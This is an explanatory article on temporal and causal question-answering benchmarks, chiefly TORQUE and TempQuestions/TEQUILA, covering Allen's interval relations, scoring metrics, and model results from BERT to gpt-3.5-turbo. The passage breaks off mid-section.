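# Temporal and causal reasoning in question-answering benchmarks

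## What temporal and causal questions ask, and how answers are scored

Question-answering systems answer questions written in ordinary language. Temporal questions ask when something happened, which event came first, or who held a post during another event. Causal questions ask what caused an event. Researchers compare systems on both kinds using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers.

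Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *TORQUE*, work through a news item about a woman and a landslide. A made-up item along the same lines will serve here:

> Snow began to fall on Monday, and heavy rainfall followed. The rainfall set off a landslide that trapped a woman in her house. Rescuers are searching for her.

- **What started before the woman was trapped?** The snow, the rainfall and the landslide. All three are in the passage, but no one sentence lists them, so a reader has to put events from two sentences on a single timeline.
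- **What caused the landslide?** The rainfall. The words "set off" settle it. The snow also came before the landslide, but nothing in the passage makes it a cause.
- **Will the rescuers reach her by Tuesday night?** The passage does not contain the answer, and on Monday no other text did either. The best anyone could offer was a probability.

### Events and relations

An event is something that happens or a state that holds for a time, and an event trigger is the word that names it. Ning and colleagues accept only verbs and nouns as triggers, such as "trapped" and "landslide". The noun "house" is not a trigger because it doesn't name an event. In "she was happy", they mark the verb "was" rather than the adjective "happy", a rule they could easily teach to crowd workers. An event need not have taken place, so "the lion didn't sleep" still contains a negated sleeping event.

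A temporal relation is the position in time of one event relative to another event or a date. Ning and colleagues write it as a triplet, such as (rainfall, before, trapped). A question about order leaves one place empty, as in (?, before, trapped), and the correct answer is the set of all events in the passage that fit. The set often has several members, but it can be empty, for example when the question is about what happened before the snow and the news item mentions no earlier event.

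A causal relation holds between two events when one brings about the other. A cause does not come later than its effect, so readers can infer something about the order of two events from a causal relation, but they cannot infer a cause from order alone. Concluding that one event caused another because it came first is the post hoc fallacy. An example would be concluding from this passage that the snow caused the landslide.

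### The 13 Allen relations

"Before" and "after" are too coarse for many questions because events have duration. Allen's *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (1983) classifies the relations between two time intervals by comparing where each begins and ends. It starts with five relations (before, equal, meets, overlaps and during), then splits "during" into three, depending on whether the shorter interval shares the longer one's start, its end, or neither. Each of the resulting seven relations except "equal" has a distinct inverse, which brings the total to 13.

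In the table, X and Y both run from noon to noon, and Y is always 10 March to 20 March.

| X to Y | Condition | X, in March | Inverse (Y to X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | X ends before Y starts | 1 to 5 | after |
| meets | X ends at the moment Y starts | 5 to 10 | met by |
| overlaps | X starts first and ends partway through Y | 5 to 15 | overlapped by |
| starts | same start, X ends first | 10 to 15 | started by |
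| during | X starts later and ends earlier | 12 to 15 | contains |
| finishes | same end, X starts later | 15 to 20 | finished by |
| equal | same start and same end | 10 to 20 | equal |

Two intervals with known endpoints stand in exactly one of these relations. Often the endpoints are unknown, so one lists every relation that remains possible. For example, "the two events did not overlap" becomes the list before, after, meets, met by. Allen saw this as an advantage over systems that give each event a range of possible dates, because such ranges can't express that two events happened at different times without also fixing their order. There are 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, possible lists, according to a reference page at UC Irvine.

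Allen also argued for treating intervals, rather than instants, as the basic units of time. Suppose someone switches on a light. If the dark interval and the lit interval both include their endpoints, the light is both on and off at the instant they meet. If neither includes its endpoints, the light is neither on nor off at that instant. Stipulating that every interval includes its start and excludes its end avoids the problem, but Allen thought this was artificial.

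The practical difficulty for question answering is that ordinary words do not map neatly onto Allen's 13 relations. *TEQUILA* (Jia, Abujabal and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Which teams did Neymar play for before joining PSG?", about a footballer's move to Paris Saint-Germain. Any earlier team is a correct answer. If the question said "team" instead of "teams", the same word "before" would naturally be read as Allen's "meets", and the answer would be the last club before the move.

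Some relations in real text do not fit a single label. Ning and colleagues discuss a report of snow disrupting transport, where the disruption started after the snow did but a reader cannot tell which ended first. A list of Allen relations can still cover this case (the snow comes before, meets, overlaps, contains or is finished by the disruption). Repeated events are harder to represent, because "the bus leaves at 10 am every day" describes a series of intervals. When Ning and colleagues inspected 200 of their test questions, they found 94 with relations that one label between two single intervals could not directly represent.

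### Time expressions and signals

*TimeML*, by Pustejovsky, Castaño and colleagues, defines a markup language for events and times in text. Annotators tag events, time expressions (dates, times of day, durations) and signals, the words that mark how things relate in time. In "John left 2 days before the attack", "left" and "attack" are events, "2 days" is a time expression and "before" is a signal. A link joins the two events, with the relation "before" and a distance of two days. TimeML has 13 relations for such links, the same number as Allen, but its set includes one for two mentions of the same event and lacks one for partial overlap.

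Jia and colleagues used these tags to define a temporal question as any question that contains a time expression or a temporal signal, or whose answer is a time. They count "first" and "last" as signals. The definition is easy to apply, but their own examples show that time words can appear in non-temporal questions and be absent from temporal ones. "After whom did Neymar's sister choose her last name?" contains "after" but is not about order in time. "Under which coaches did Neymar play in Barcelona?" has no time word, yet only coaches whose spell at the club overlapped with his are correct.

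TimeML has link types for temporal relations but none for cause. Pustejovsky and colleagues state that causation is more than one event preceding another, but they annotate "The rains caused the flooding" with two temporal links, one marking the causing as the same event as the rains and the other placing it before the flooding. For "He kicked the ball, and it rose into the air", the annotator can mark only that the kick came first. When a text has no causal verb, the markup therefore doesn't distinguish a cause from an event that merely happened earlier.

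### Where the answer comes from

Three sources of answers matter in these benchmarks, and they are easy to confuse because the questions can look alike.

In reading comprehension, the source is a passage that the system receives with the question. TORQUE, for example, is a dataset of questions about the order of events in short news passages. Each passage comes with a standard question about which of its events have yet to happen. If the passage says a woman is "expecting the birth of her first child", the birth is a correct answer, and the system doesn't have to predict whether or when it will take place.

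The source may instead be a knowledge base, a database of facts about people, places and events. Some of these facts have a time scope, the start and end dates between which they hold. To answer the question about Neymar's earlier teams, a system looks up his teams, when he played for each, and when he joined Paris Saint-Germain (August 2017), then compares the dates. TempQuestions contains 1,271 questions of this type, with answers from the knowledge base Freebase. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Temporal Question* page, a newer set of 16,181 questions, TimeQuestions, has replaced it. TEQUILA is often listed with these datasets, but it is a method that runs on top of an existing knowledge-base system and helps it handle time conditions. Jia and colleagues tested it on TempQuestions.

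A question may also concern an outcome that is not yet known. *ForecastQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) contains questions about news events and restricts systems to articles from before a cut-off date. One example, with a cut-off of 1 September 2019, is "Will primary schools in Europe admit non-vaccinated children around September 2019?" The cut-off, rather than the wording, makes this a forecasting question. If the system is given an article that reports the outcome, the same question becomes reading comprehension. Jin and colleagues made this change themselves to check that their questions had findable answers.

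A benchmark's evidence and its answers can come from different sources. *It's High Time*, a survey by Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), correctly lists "news" as the knowledge source for both TORQUE and ForecastQA, but the news available to the system contains the answer only in TORQUE. The survey also describes datasets about future events as relatively rare.

Jin and colleagues group TempQuestions, TEQUILA and TORQUE, along with a 2018 work by Sun and colleagues, as examples of question answering that tests the understanding of temporal and causal relations. The grouping suits their purpose, which was to contrast all of this work with forecasting, but it describes the three named works loosely. TempQuestions and TEQUILA are not reading comprehension in the strict sense, since they have no passage to read. The term "causal" also has little support, since neither the scheme used to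 sort TempQuestions nor the one used for TORQUE has a category for causes. Jia and colleagues sort TempQuestions into questions with an explicit time condition, an implicit one, an ordinal such as "first", or a time as the answer. Ning and colleagues sort a sample of TORQUE's questions by kinds of order, by whether events are certain, negated or hypothetical, and by a few other features such as opinions and intentions.

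### Exact match, F1 and macro-F1

The answer to a question about order is a set of events, so a system can be partly right. For the earlier question about what started before the woman was trapped, the reference answer is snow, rainfall and landslide. A system that gives only snow and landslide has found two of the three events.

- Precision is the share of given answers that are right: 2 of 2, or 1.
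- Recall is the share of right answers that the system gave: 2 of 3, or 2/3.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: (2 × 1 × 2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8.
- Exact match is 0, because the two sets differ.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot get a high F1 by naming every event in the passage. TORQUE passages average about eight events. A system that returned all eight when three were correct would have a recall of 1, a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of only 0.55. Exact match is stricter, because an answer that is almost right scores zero, the same as one that is entirely wrong.

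Macro-F1 summarizes a system's results in one figure by averaging separate F1 scores. What each score covers depends on the task, and in classification it covers one class. For example, if 90 of 100 event pairs have the relation "before" and 10 have the relation "after", a system that always answers "before" is right for 90% of the pairs. Its F1 is 0.95 for "before" and 0 for "after", so its macro-F1 is 0.47. The reason to use macro-F1 in classification is that it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

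TORQUE's "macro F1" is calculated per question, since the dataset has no classes to average over. *Understand before Answer* (Huang, Geng et al., 2022) describes the official scoring program, which compares the system's answer with those of every annotator who worked on the question, keeps the best result, and then aggregates across questions. This is somewhat generous, because "snow and landslide" would count as an exact match if one annotator had overlooked the rainfall.

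Jia and colleagues also average by question, computing F1 for each question and then taking the mean. The result generally differs from the F1 of the mean precision and mean recall, which can confuse readers of their tables. For AQQU, one of the knowledge-base systems they tested without TEQUILA, they report a precision of 24.6, a recall of 48.0 and an F1 of 27.2 on TempQuestions, whereas the harmonic mean of 24.6 and 48.0 is 32.5.

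Each ForecastQA question has two or four choices and one correct answer, so Jin and colleagues report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. They also measure how far the system's probabilities were from the outcome. Percentages from different benchmarks are not comparable because chance scores differ. Random guessing gets 48.6% on ForecastQA's yes-no questions and 25.3% on those with four choices. A system that picked a random subset of eight events would match a reference set exactly about once in 256 attempts, so an exact match of 50% on TORQUE is far above chance, while 50% on yes-no forecasts is close to chance.

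## TORQUE: the order of events in a news passage

Ning and colleagues presented TORQUE in November 2020 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. At the time, reading comprehension datasets had almost no questions about the order of events. Researchers who studied order mostly had annotators label pairs of events in a text, choosing one relation for each pair from a fixed set, such as "before", "after" or "vague". TORQUE replaces these labels with questions in ordinary English.

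### Why questions replaced labels

Ning and colleagues explain the change from labels to questions with the example of a lion that eats a large meal and then sleeps for 24 hours. An annotator would label the meal as "before" the sleep. With only one label per pair of events, the annotator would have to use "before" even if the sentence said that the lion *may* have eaten before sleeping, *will* sleep if it eats, *used to* sleep after large meals, or *didn't* sleep after this one. Yet the negated version contains no sleep, and the version about the lion's habits contains many meals and sleeps. The wording of a question can distinguish these cases. "What might the lion do before sleeping?" is about the uncertain version, and "What didn't the lion do after a large meal?" is about the negated one. Earlier projects had annotators sort events into such categories before comparing them, and some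 projects dropped the categories that were hardest to annotate.

Other relations are unclear. In the report of snow disrupting transport, rain is also causing floods, and the reader can't tell from the text whether the disruption or the flooding began first. An annotator has to label the pair "vague", but the question "What happens at about the same time as the disruption?" has a clear answer, the flooding.

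Labelling schemes also need rules about which pairs of events to compare. Suppose a sentence says that a passerby called the police to report a body but the line was busy. The call can be placed in time relative to the busy line, but the reporting can't, because the passerby never got through. Ning and colleagues found it hard to state a general rule that excludes such pairs, but people who write questions avoid them without being told to, since someone who has read the sentence wouldn't ask what happened after the passerby reported the body.

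In the sample of 200 test questions, 94 don't fit a single-interval label. Roughly a quarter of the 200 are fuzzy, mostly questions about what *started* before something or what was going on during it. Uncertain events account for 10%, negated ones for 5%, hypothetical ones for 2% and repeated ones for 1%. The argument for using questions instead of labels therefore rests more on ordinary words like "started" than on repeated events like the lions' habits. A list of Allen relations can cover these fuzzy cases, as with the snow and the disruption. The argument is therefore strong against one label per pair but weaker against lists of labels, except for negated and hypothetical events, where a list of interval relations doesn't help either.

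Ning and colleagues acknowledge that what a system learns from answering questions may be difficult to transfer to tasks in other formats.

### Building the dataset

TORQUE's passages come from the news articles used in TempEval-3, a 2013 competition in extracting events and temporal relations from text. ESTER, a later dataset of questions about causes and other links between events, drew on the same articles. Ning and colleagues turned the 2,800 articles into a pool of 26,000 passages, each two adjacent sentences long. Earlier work had found that two sentences are enough to capture most non-trivial temporal relations in a text. With passages this short, TORQUE can't test whether a system follows events through a whole article.

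Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, went through these steps for each passage they took on:

1. Mark all the events.
2. Answer three fixed questions: which events have finished, which have begun but not finished, and which will happen in the future.
3. Write a question about order, and pick its answers from the marked events.
4. Change the temporal relation in that question to make one or more new questions, and answer those too.

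In step 4, workers wrote contrast questions, which are meant to penalize shortcuts. Given the sentence "He ate his breakfast and went out," a system can answer "What happened after he ate his breakfast?" without understanding "after", because "went" is the only event not mentioned in the question. If the worker changes "after" to "before", the correct answer becomes "none", and a system that picks the remaining event gets it wrong. Workers had to keep the event in the question and change only the relation, in a way that also changed the answer, so replacing "happened" with "occurred" didn't count.

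Workers earned $6 per job for writing at least 12 questions on up to three passages, plus 50 cents for each extra question. This encouraged them to alter existing questions, which is quicker than inventing new ones, and half of the questions they wrote are alterations of other questions. The whole dataset cost about $15,000.

Ning and colleagues screened the workers twice. About one in three passed a test on marking events and on asking and answering temporal questions. Those who passed did a small batch of real work, and about a third of these batches were good enough. Sixty people wrote the dataset, and none contributed much more than 5% of it.

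Other workers then checked the annotations for a random fifth of the articles. Four workers reviewed each list of events, and a majority vote of the original annotator and the four reviewers decided which events stayed. Two workers reviewed each set of answers. Ning and colleagues added items meant to be wrong to both kinds of list, so that reviewers couldn't just approve everything. Reviewers accepted 12.3% of the answers added at random, which is close to the share that happened to be correct. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that 11.6% of the added answers were right.

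Workers agreed less about answers than about events. When Ning and colleagues compared each worker's choices with the majority's, the F1 was 94.2% for events and 84.7% for answers. They accepted every worker's final set of answers as correct instead of taking a majority vote.

The finished dataset has 3,200 passages (about 2,900 distinct ones, because the random draw allowed repeats), 24,900 events, 21,200 questions written by workers and 9,500 instances of the fixed questions. The fifth of the questions that had been checked was split into a development set (5% of all questions) and a test set (15%). Every answer in TORQUE is a word from the passage, although Piryani and colleagues list the answers as "abstractive", meaning freely worded.

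### The landslide passage

The landslide passage has two sentences. The first reports heavy snow disrupting transport across the UK and heavy rain flooding the south-west of England. In the second, rescuers searching for a woman trapped by a landslide at her home in Cornwall say they have found a body. Small changes to a question about this passage lead to very different answers.

| Question | Events that fit |
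|---|---|
| What had started before a woman was trapped? | snow, rainfall, landslide |
| What happened before a woman was trapped? | landslide |
| What happened while a woman was trapped? | searching |
| What happened after a woman was trapped? | searching, found, said |
| What happened before the snow started? | none |

The snow and the rain began before the landslide trapped the woman and were still falling at the time of the report. They are therefore correct answers to a question about what "had started" before she was trapped, but not to one about what "happened" before then. The search began after she was trapped and continued while she was still trapped, so it answers two of the questions.

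Ning and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, on questions like these. Other developers had trained both versions on SQuAD, a general reading comprehension dataset. One version answered "a landslide" to the questions about what happened before, during and after the trapping. The other gave the same answer for before and during, but answered "they had found a body" for after. When asked what happened before the snow started, one gave the landslide and the other gave both the landslide and the rainfall. Both had evidently learned to find a prominent event near the question's words in the passage, and the temporal word made little difference.

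About 22% of the evaluation questions have no answer, according to *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), so a system that always answers "none" gets an exact-match score of about 22%. This is a more useful baseline than random guessing, which almost never produces the right set.

None of these questions is about causes. According to ITV's *The Looe landslip tragedy* (2016), an inquest heard that torrential rain triggered the landslip, but a system that identified the snow as the cause would lose no points on TORQUE.

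### The 2020 baseline

In Ning and colleagues' baseline, the question and the passage go together into RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters. It represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector that depends on the token's context. A small classifier then uses these vectors to label each token in the passage as an answer or not. The researchers trained both parts on TORQUE's training questions. The model doesn't receive the list of marked events, so it also has to learn that "landslide" can be an answer and "body" can't.

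These are the test results from 2020, in percent. The last two columns split the exact match by type of question.

| | F1 | Exact match | Consistency | Exact match, fixed questions | Exact match, written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95.3 | 84.5 | 82.5 | 89.7 | 82.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.2 | 51.1 | 34.5 | 54.3 | 49.8 |
| BERT-base | 67.2 | 39.8 | 23.6 | 46.2 | 37.1 |

RoBERTa-large scores below the human by 20 points on F1, 33 on exact match and 48 on consistency. Its F1 of 75 and exact match of 51 mean that many answers were partly right. Exact match is hard to achieve when a passage has eight events. A model that judged each event correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight right in only about 51% of cases.

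Consistency measures performance on whole groups of contrast questions, and Ning and colleagues define it in two ways. In the text of the paper, a group counts only if the model's answers match exactly on every question in it. In the caption of the results table, each question in the group needs an F1 of at least 80%. The version with the F1 threshold is the one in use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Chaining Event Spans for Temporal Relation Grounding*, give it as the official metric, and one of the human scores from 2020 also points to it. On the fixed questions, human consistency was 90.9, higher than the exact match of 89.7. With complete groups of three questions, that is impossible if a single inexact answer fails the group. (It's only a hint, because a sample of 100 questions may have contained incomplete groups.)

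The threshold makes the score more lenient than "consistency" suggests. A system that finds two of three correct events and adds no wrong ones has an F1 of exactly 0.8, which is enough to pass. But if the correct answer is "none", a system that gives any event fails the question and therefore the whole group.

The human scores come from one of the paper's authors, who answered 100 test questions. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the exact-match score by about seven points in either direction. The author also knew the annotation rules better than most readers would, and the scoring raises the result by keeping the best match among several annotators' answers. These factors don't explain the whole 33-point gap, but they mean that 84.5 is a rough estimate of what a careful, well-informed person can do, not an upper limit.

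Ning and colleagues trained RoBERTa on smaller portions of the training set to test whether more data would have helped. With 10% of the data, the model learned nothing useful and rejected every token. With 50%, or about 12,000 questions, it did almost as well as with all of them, so adding more questions of the same kind would probably have helped little. That conclusion holds for this model and this training method. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from the model, the yes-or-no setup or disagreement among annotators.

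### What "in the future" means

Ning and colleagues treat the passage as true and interpret words about time relative to the moment it was written. So answering the fixed question "What will happen in the future?" doesn't require a forecast, as the example of the expected birth showed.

Fang and colleagues give an example from an old news item about India's budget for 1997–98. A previous government's minister had drawn up the budget, the new prime minister had adopted it, and it was "to be approved by parliament this week". The correct answer is "approved", and it would still be correct if parliament had rejected the budget. An event that did happen later isn't a correct answer if the passage doesn't mention it. The inquest into the landslide took place, for example, but the landslide passage mentions no events after the time of the report, so the correct answer is "none".

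The budget question tests whether a reader notices phrases such as "to be approved". In about 90% of its uses in TORQUE's training data, "approve" names an event that has already happened, and in about 5% it names a future one. A model that relies on these frequencies would get the question wrong.

### Later models trained on TORQUE

Researchers have since tried several ways to improve on the baseline. Kim and colleagues collected the test scores and added those of their own systems and a prompted language model.

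| System | F1 | Exact match | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (2020) | 75.2 | 51.1 | 34.5 |
| ECONET | 76.3 | 52.0 | 37.0 |
| OTR-QA | 76.3 | 52.6 | 37.1 |
| UBA | 76.1 | 51.0 | 38.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 76.3 | 52.2 | 37.3 |
| TRN with RoBERTa-large | 76.9 | 52.8 | 38.1 |
| TRN with DeBERTa-v3-large | 77.3 | 53.5 | 38.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, one example | 30.4 | 28.4 | 3.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, three examples | 34.3 | 30.9 | 3.5 |

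Among the trained systems, ECONET gets extra training on other text, using a dictionary of 40 common temporal expressions. UBA, by Huang and colleagues, separates the part of the question that names an event from the part that names a relation, and also uses a dictionary. OTR-QA learns which questions are similar from how much their answers overlap. The DeBERTa-v3-large system only replaces RoBERTa with a newer language model.

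Kim and colleagues object to relying on answer overlap because two questions with different meanings can share answers by coincidence. For example, a long event may correctly answer both a "while" question and a "probably ended after" question. Their Timeline Reasoning Network (TRN) first answers each question separately. It then compares each word in the passage across all the questions about the same event, so that evidence from one question can correct the answer to another. In one of their examples, a news item about an FBI chief's visit to the Tanzanian capital after a bombing, a comparison model trained on answer overlap placed the explosion both before and during the visit, while TRN placed it only before. Removing the step that compares questions lowered TRN's exact match on the development set from 53.6 to 51.9.

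Models have improved on TORQUE, but only slightly, and some of the improvement may come from how the researchers tested them. TRN needs the companion questions to answer, and someone with a single question wouldn't supply them. Kim and colleagues also report their best test run, to match some earlier papers, while the 2020 baseline is an average of three runs. As reported, the best exact-match score rose by 2.4 points in about five years and is still some 31 points below the human score. Better encoders and methods designed for temporal questions helped little more than extra training data would have.

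Part of the explanation may be that these models learn what usually happens. In TORQUE's training data, for instance, killings mostly come before arrests. Fang and colleagues picked out development questions whose passages run against such regularities, and tested RoBERTa-large on these and on the rest. Where the order of events went against the usual pattern of verb tenses, exact match was 33.5%, compared with 50.7% on the rest. Where it went against the order in which the text mentions the events, the figures were 31.4% and 48.4%. F1 fell by much less, from 75.0 to 72.9 for tense, so the model still found most of the right events but more often got one of them wrong. The unusual questions may also be harder for other reasons. In a small set of 68 questions where the grammatical link between events was misleading, the model had a higher exact match than on the others.

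To counter the habit, Fang and colleagues had another language model write short stories in which pairs of events occur in an unusual order, and added these to the training data. Exact match rose from 50.4% to 51.0% overall, and from 39.1% to 40.5% on average across the sets of unusual questions.

*Learning to Decompose*, by Zhou, Richardson and colleagues (2022), reports a much larger gain, but on a different task. It uses TORQUE for semantic parsing, which means turning a question into a formal structure, and reports improvements of 22 to 32 points over its starting model on TORQUE and one other dataset. These gains can't be compared with scores for finding the right events in a passage.

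### Scores for prompted language models

The only published scores for models not trained on TORQUE are for older models. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) on the 1,483 development questions. Their prompt gave the question, then a list of all marked events with an instruction to select none or several, then the passage. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 8.4% on exact match and 45.5 on F1, while ChatGPT scored 17.7% and 40.7. RoBERTa-large, when trained on TORQUE, scored 50.4% and 75.7 on the same questions.

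Fang and colleagues say that both models tended to answer "none" when they had no examples. But this can't be the main explanation for GPT-3.5's score of 8.4%. Always answering "none" would have scored about 22%, so GPT-3.5 must have named events for at least three in five of the questions that have no answer.

GPT-3.5 did better when the prompt put the passage before the question. Fang and colleagues tested both orders with three worked examples. The model averaged an exact match of 20.4% and an F1 of 55.2 with the passage first, and 13.5% and 47.8 in the original order, with the question first.

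Kim and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo with a different prompt. They didn't list the events, but they stated that each event corresponds to exactly one word, told the model to select "None" if no event fitted, and used the landslide passage as a worked example. With one example, the model had an exact match of 26.1% and an F1 of 28.2 on the development set. Fang and colleagues, who had also given ChatGPT one example, found an exact match of 3.9% and an F1 of 43.9 on the same set.

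A difference that large between two tests of much the same model is due more to the tests than to the model. Giving a model a list of events to choose from may lead it to choose too many, which produces many partly right answers and few exact ones. Explicitly offering "None" has the opposite effect, which helps when a fifth of the questions have no answer. The two papers may also calculate F1 differently. Fang and colleagues state that answering "none" every time gives an F1 near zero, but the score would be higher if a correct "none" earned full credit like any other exact match. Both tests also put prompted models at a disadvantage, because a trained model learns what TORQUE counts as an event, such as "was" in "she was happy", from thousands of examples, while a prompted model has to guess the convention from three or fewer.

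No published TORQUE score has turned up for any language model released from 2024 to 2026. Kim and colleagues published their paper in 2025, but the language model they used dates from 2023. Recent evaluations use other tests. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses nine temporal datasets chosen to cover a broad range of tasks, but not TORQUE. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reading comprehension about time is not a common task in current research. The low scores from 2023 are a poor guide to how today's models would perform, because even then the scores depended heavily on the prompt.

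Testing a current model on TORQUE would take little work. Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) withhold the test answers from the project's public repository, *TORQUE-dataset*, so an official score requires a submission to their leaderboard. The development questions and answers are public, but they have been online since 2020, and a recent model may well have been trained on them.

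## TempQuestions and TEQUILA: questions answered from dated facts

A system with a knowledge base can compare dates instead of inferring the order of events from a passage, as TORQUE's readers do. *TempQuestions* (Jia, Abujabal and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first dataset of temporal questions for knowledge bases. Six months later the same five researchers presented TEQUILA, which adds date comparisons to question-answering systems that lack them.

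### Four classes of question

The 1,271 questions in TempQuestions, all temporal by the definition given earlier, fall into four classes.

| Class | Role of time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The question gives a date | "what currency is used in germany 2012?" |
| Implicit | The question names an event, and the system has to find its date | "who was governor of oregon when shanghai noon was released?" |
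| Ordinal | The question asks for a position in a sequence | "who is the first husband of julia roberts?" |
| Temporal answer | The answer is a date or period | "when did francesco sabatini start working on the puerta de san vicente?" |

TEQUILA helped a system answer the last three questions in 2018. The explicit example comes from TimeQuestions, a later dataset with the same classes. A question can belong to more than one class. For example, a question asking for Julie Andrews's first film after her divorce is both ordinal and implicit. *Tiq* (Jia, Christmann and Weikum, 2024) counts only 209 implicit questions in TempQuestions.

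TempQuestions consists of questions selected from three general datasets, Free917, WebQuestions and ComplexQuestions, whose questions already had answers in Freebase. Saxena, Chakrabarti and Talukdar (2021), in *Question Answering Over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, describe the filter as a set of trigger words, such as "before" and "after", plus some further constraints. Temporal questions are fairly rare in such datasets and make up less than 16% of WebQuestions.

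Because people wrote these questions for other purposes, many require little reasoning about time. Neelam, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark for Generalizable and Interpretable Temporal Question Answering over Knowledge Bases*, sorted 839 of them by difficulty. They rated 563 (67%) as simple, meaning they involve one event and need no temporal reasoning ("When was Titanic movie released?"), 225 as medium and 51 as complex. One complex question asks who was US president when Douglas Bravo, a Venezuelan guerrilla leader, was a teenager, so a system has to work out the years from his date of birth. The 839 are those whose answers Neelam and colleagues could find in another knowledge base, Wikidata, and the full set may be somewhat harder. Still, a system could get a good score on TempQuestions mostly by looking up single facts.

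### The four stages of TEQUILA

TEQUILA first detects whether a question is temporal, using HeidelTime (a program that tags dates), a list of named events from Freebase, and a small dictionary of signal words and ordinals. It uses patterns such as "in what year" to identify questions whose answer is a time.

In the second stage, TEQUILA splits the question at the signal word. The part before it becomes a question without a time condition, and the part after it becomes a question about a date. Each needs an entity (such as Neymar) and a relation (such as joining a club). If the second part lacks one of them, TEQUILA copies it from the first part.

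| After the signal word | Original question | Question about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Entity and relation | "where did neymar play before he joined barcelona?" | "when neymar joined barcelona?" |
| Relation only | "where did neymar live before playing for clubs?" | "when neymar playing for clubs?" |
| Entity only | "who was the brazil team captain before neymar?" | "when neymar was the brazil team captain?" |
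| Name of an event | "where did neymar play during south africa world cup?" | "when did south africa world cup happen?" |

Some of the results are ungrammatical, but Jia and colleagues found that the systems underneath TEQUILA could cope with that.

The third stage passes both questions to one of those systems, which translates them into database queries, one returning candidate answers and the other a date. TEQUILA then has to find the time scope of each candidate, and the difficulty depends on how Freebase stores the fact. A marriage record contains both the spouse and the date, but a football club's list of players may have no dates, in which case the dates a player joined and left are under a separate heading. TEQUILA chooses among the headings with dates by turning their names into word vectors and picking the closest match to the original relation.

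The fourth stage compares intervals. Here A is the time scope of a candidate answer and C is the period that the question names.

| Relation | Signal words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| BEFORE | before, prior to | end of A ≤ start of C |
| AFTER | after | start of A ≥ end of C |
| OVERLAP | during, while, when, since, until, in, at the same time as | C ends within A, or C starts within A, or A lies within C |

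For ordinals, TEQUILA sorts the candidates by date and picks the one in the right position.

The three options for OVERLAP reduce to one test, which is that A starts no later than C ends and C starts no later than A ends. Neelam and colleagues use this shorter form in their query for "who was the US president during cold war?" The test accepts 11 of the 13 Allen relations, all except "before" and "after", so it is much broader than Allen's "overlaps". Because the conditions use ≤ rather than <, two periods that meet at a single point satisfy both BEFORE and OVERLAP. If a knowledge base records only years, someone who left a post in 2017 would count as having held it both before and during a 2017 event.

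### Neymar's teams

TEQUILA splits "Which teams did Neymar play for before joining PSG?" into "Which teams did Neymar play for?" and "When did Neymar join PSG?" The answer to the second question is August 2017. Because the original question asks about teams before PSG, TEQUILA keeps a team only if his time there had ended by that date.

| Candidate | Time scope | Ended by August 2017? |
|---|---|---|
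| Santos | 2009 to 2013 | yes |
| Barcelona | 2013 to August 2017 | yes |
| Paris Saint-Germain | August 2017 to 2023 | no |
| Al-Hilal | 2023 to 2025 | no |

The answer is Santos and Barcelona. Brazil's national team doesn't count, although Neymar had played for it since 2010, because he was still playing for it in August 2017. TEQUILA's BEFORE means "finished before", and it has no separate condition for "started before". Many of TORQUE's questions depend on this distinction.

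If the question uses the word "team", the relation becomes "meets", which leaves only Barcelona. Under a strict reading of "meets", Neymar would have to leave Barcelona at the exact moment he joined Paris Saint-Germain, and a player who spent a month without a club would have no previous team. In practice, researchers use a looser rule. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' online demo of TEQUILA lets users choose between "Before/After" and "Meet/Met_by", and the second option keeps only the candidates nearest in time. Neelam and colleagues take a similar approach to "What team did joe hart play for before man city?", using a query that sorts the goalkeeper's earlier teams by end date and keeps the latest.

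### What TEQUILA gained and lost

Jia and colleagues tested TEQUILA on top of two systems, AQQU and QUINT, which were designed for simple questions and had no special support for time. The table shows the results on TempQuestions in percent, with F1 by class in the last four columns.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Explicit | Implicit | Temporal answer | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
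| AQQU | 24.6 | 48.0 | 27.2 | 31.1 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 32.7 |
| AQQU with TEQUILA | 36.0 | 42.3 | 36.7 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 27.7 | 38.6 |
| QUINT | 27.3 | 52.8 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 27.0 | 27.3 | 26.1 |
| QUINT with TEQUILA | 33.1 | 44.6 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 15.7 | 29.4 | 37.7 |

F1 rose by 9.5 points with AQQU and by 4.0 with QUINT. Precision rose and recall fell in both cases, as one would expect from a filter. A system that ignores "before joining PSG" may list all of Neymar's clubs, including the wrong ones. Comparing dates removes the wrong clubs, but it also removes a right one if TEQUILA has found the wrong date for it. In the demo, users can keep candidates that have no date, which favours recall, or leave them out, which favours precision.

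Questions with temporal answers improved least, by 0.3 and 2.1 points. Many of them ask only when something happened, so there is no time condition to apply.

On implicit questions, F1 doubled with AQQU but fell from 27.0 to 15.7 with QUINT, whose precision and recall both fell. The drop contradicts Jia and colleagues' claim that F1 improved overall and in each class, and they don't discuss it. Both systems use the same date tests, so QUINT's handling of the rewritten questions is a more likely cause than the tests. The dataset has 209 implicit questions, so the drop lowered QUINT's overall F1 by roughly two points.

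Jia and colleagues describe three kinds of error, without saying how common each was.

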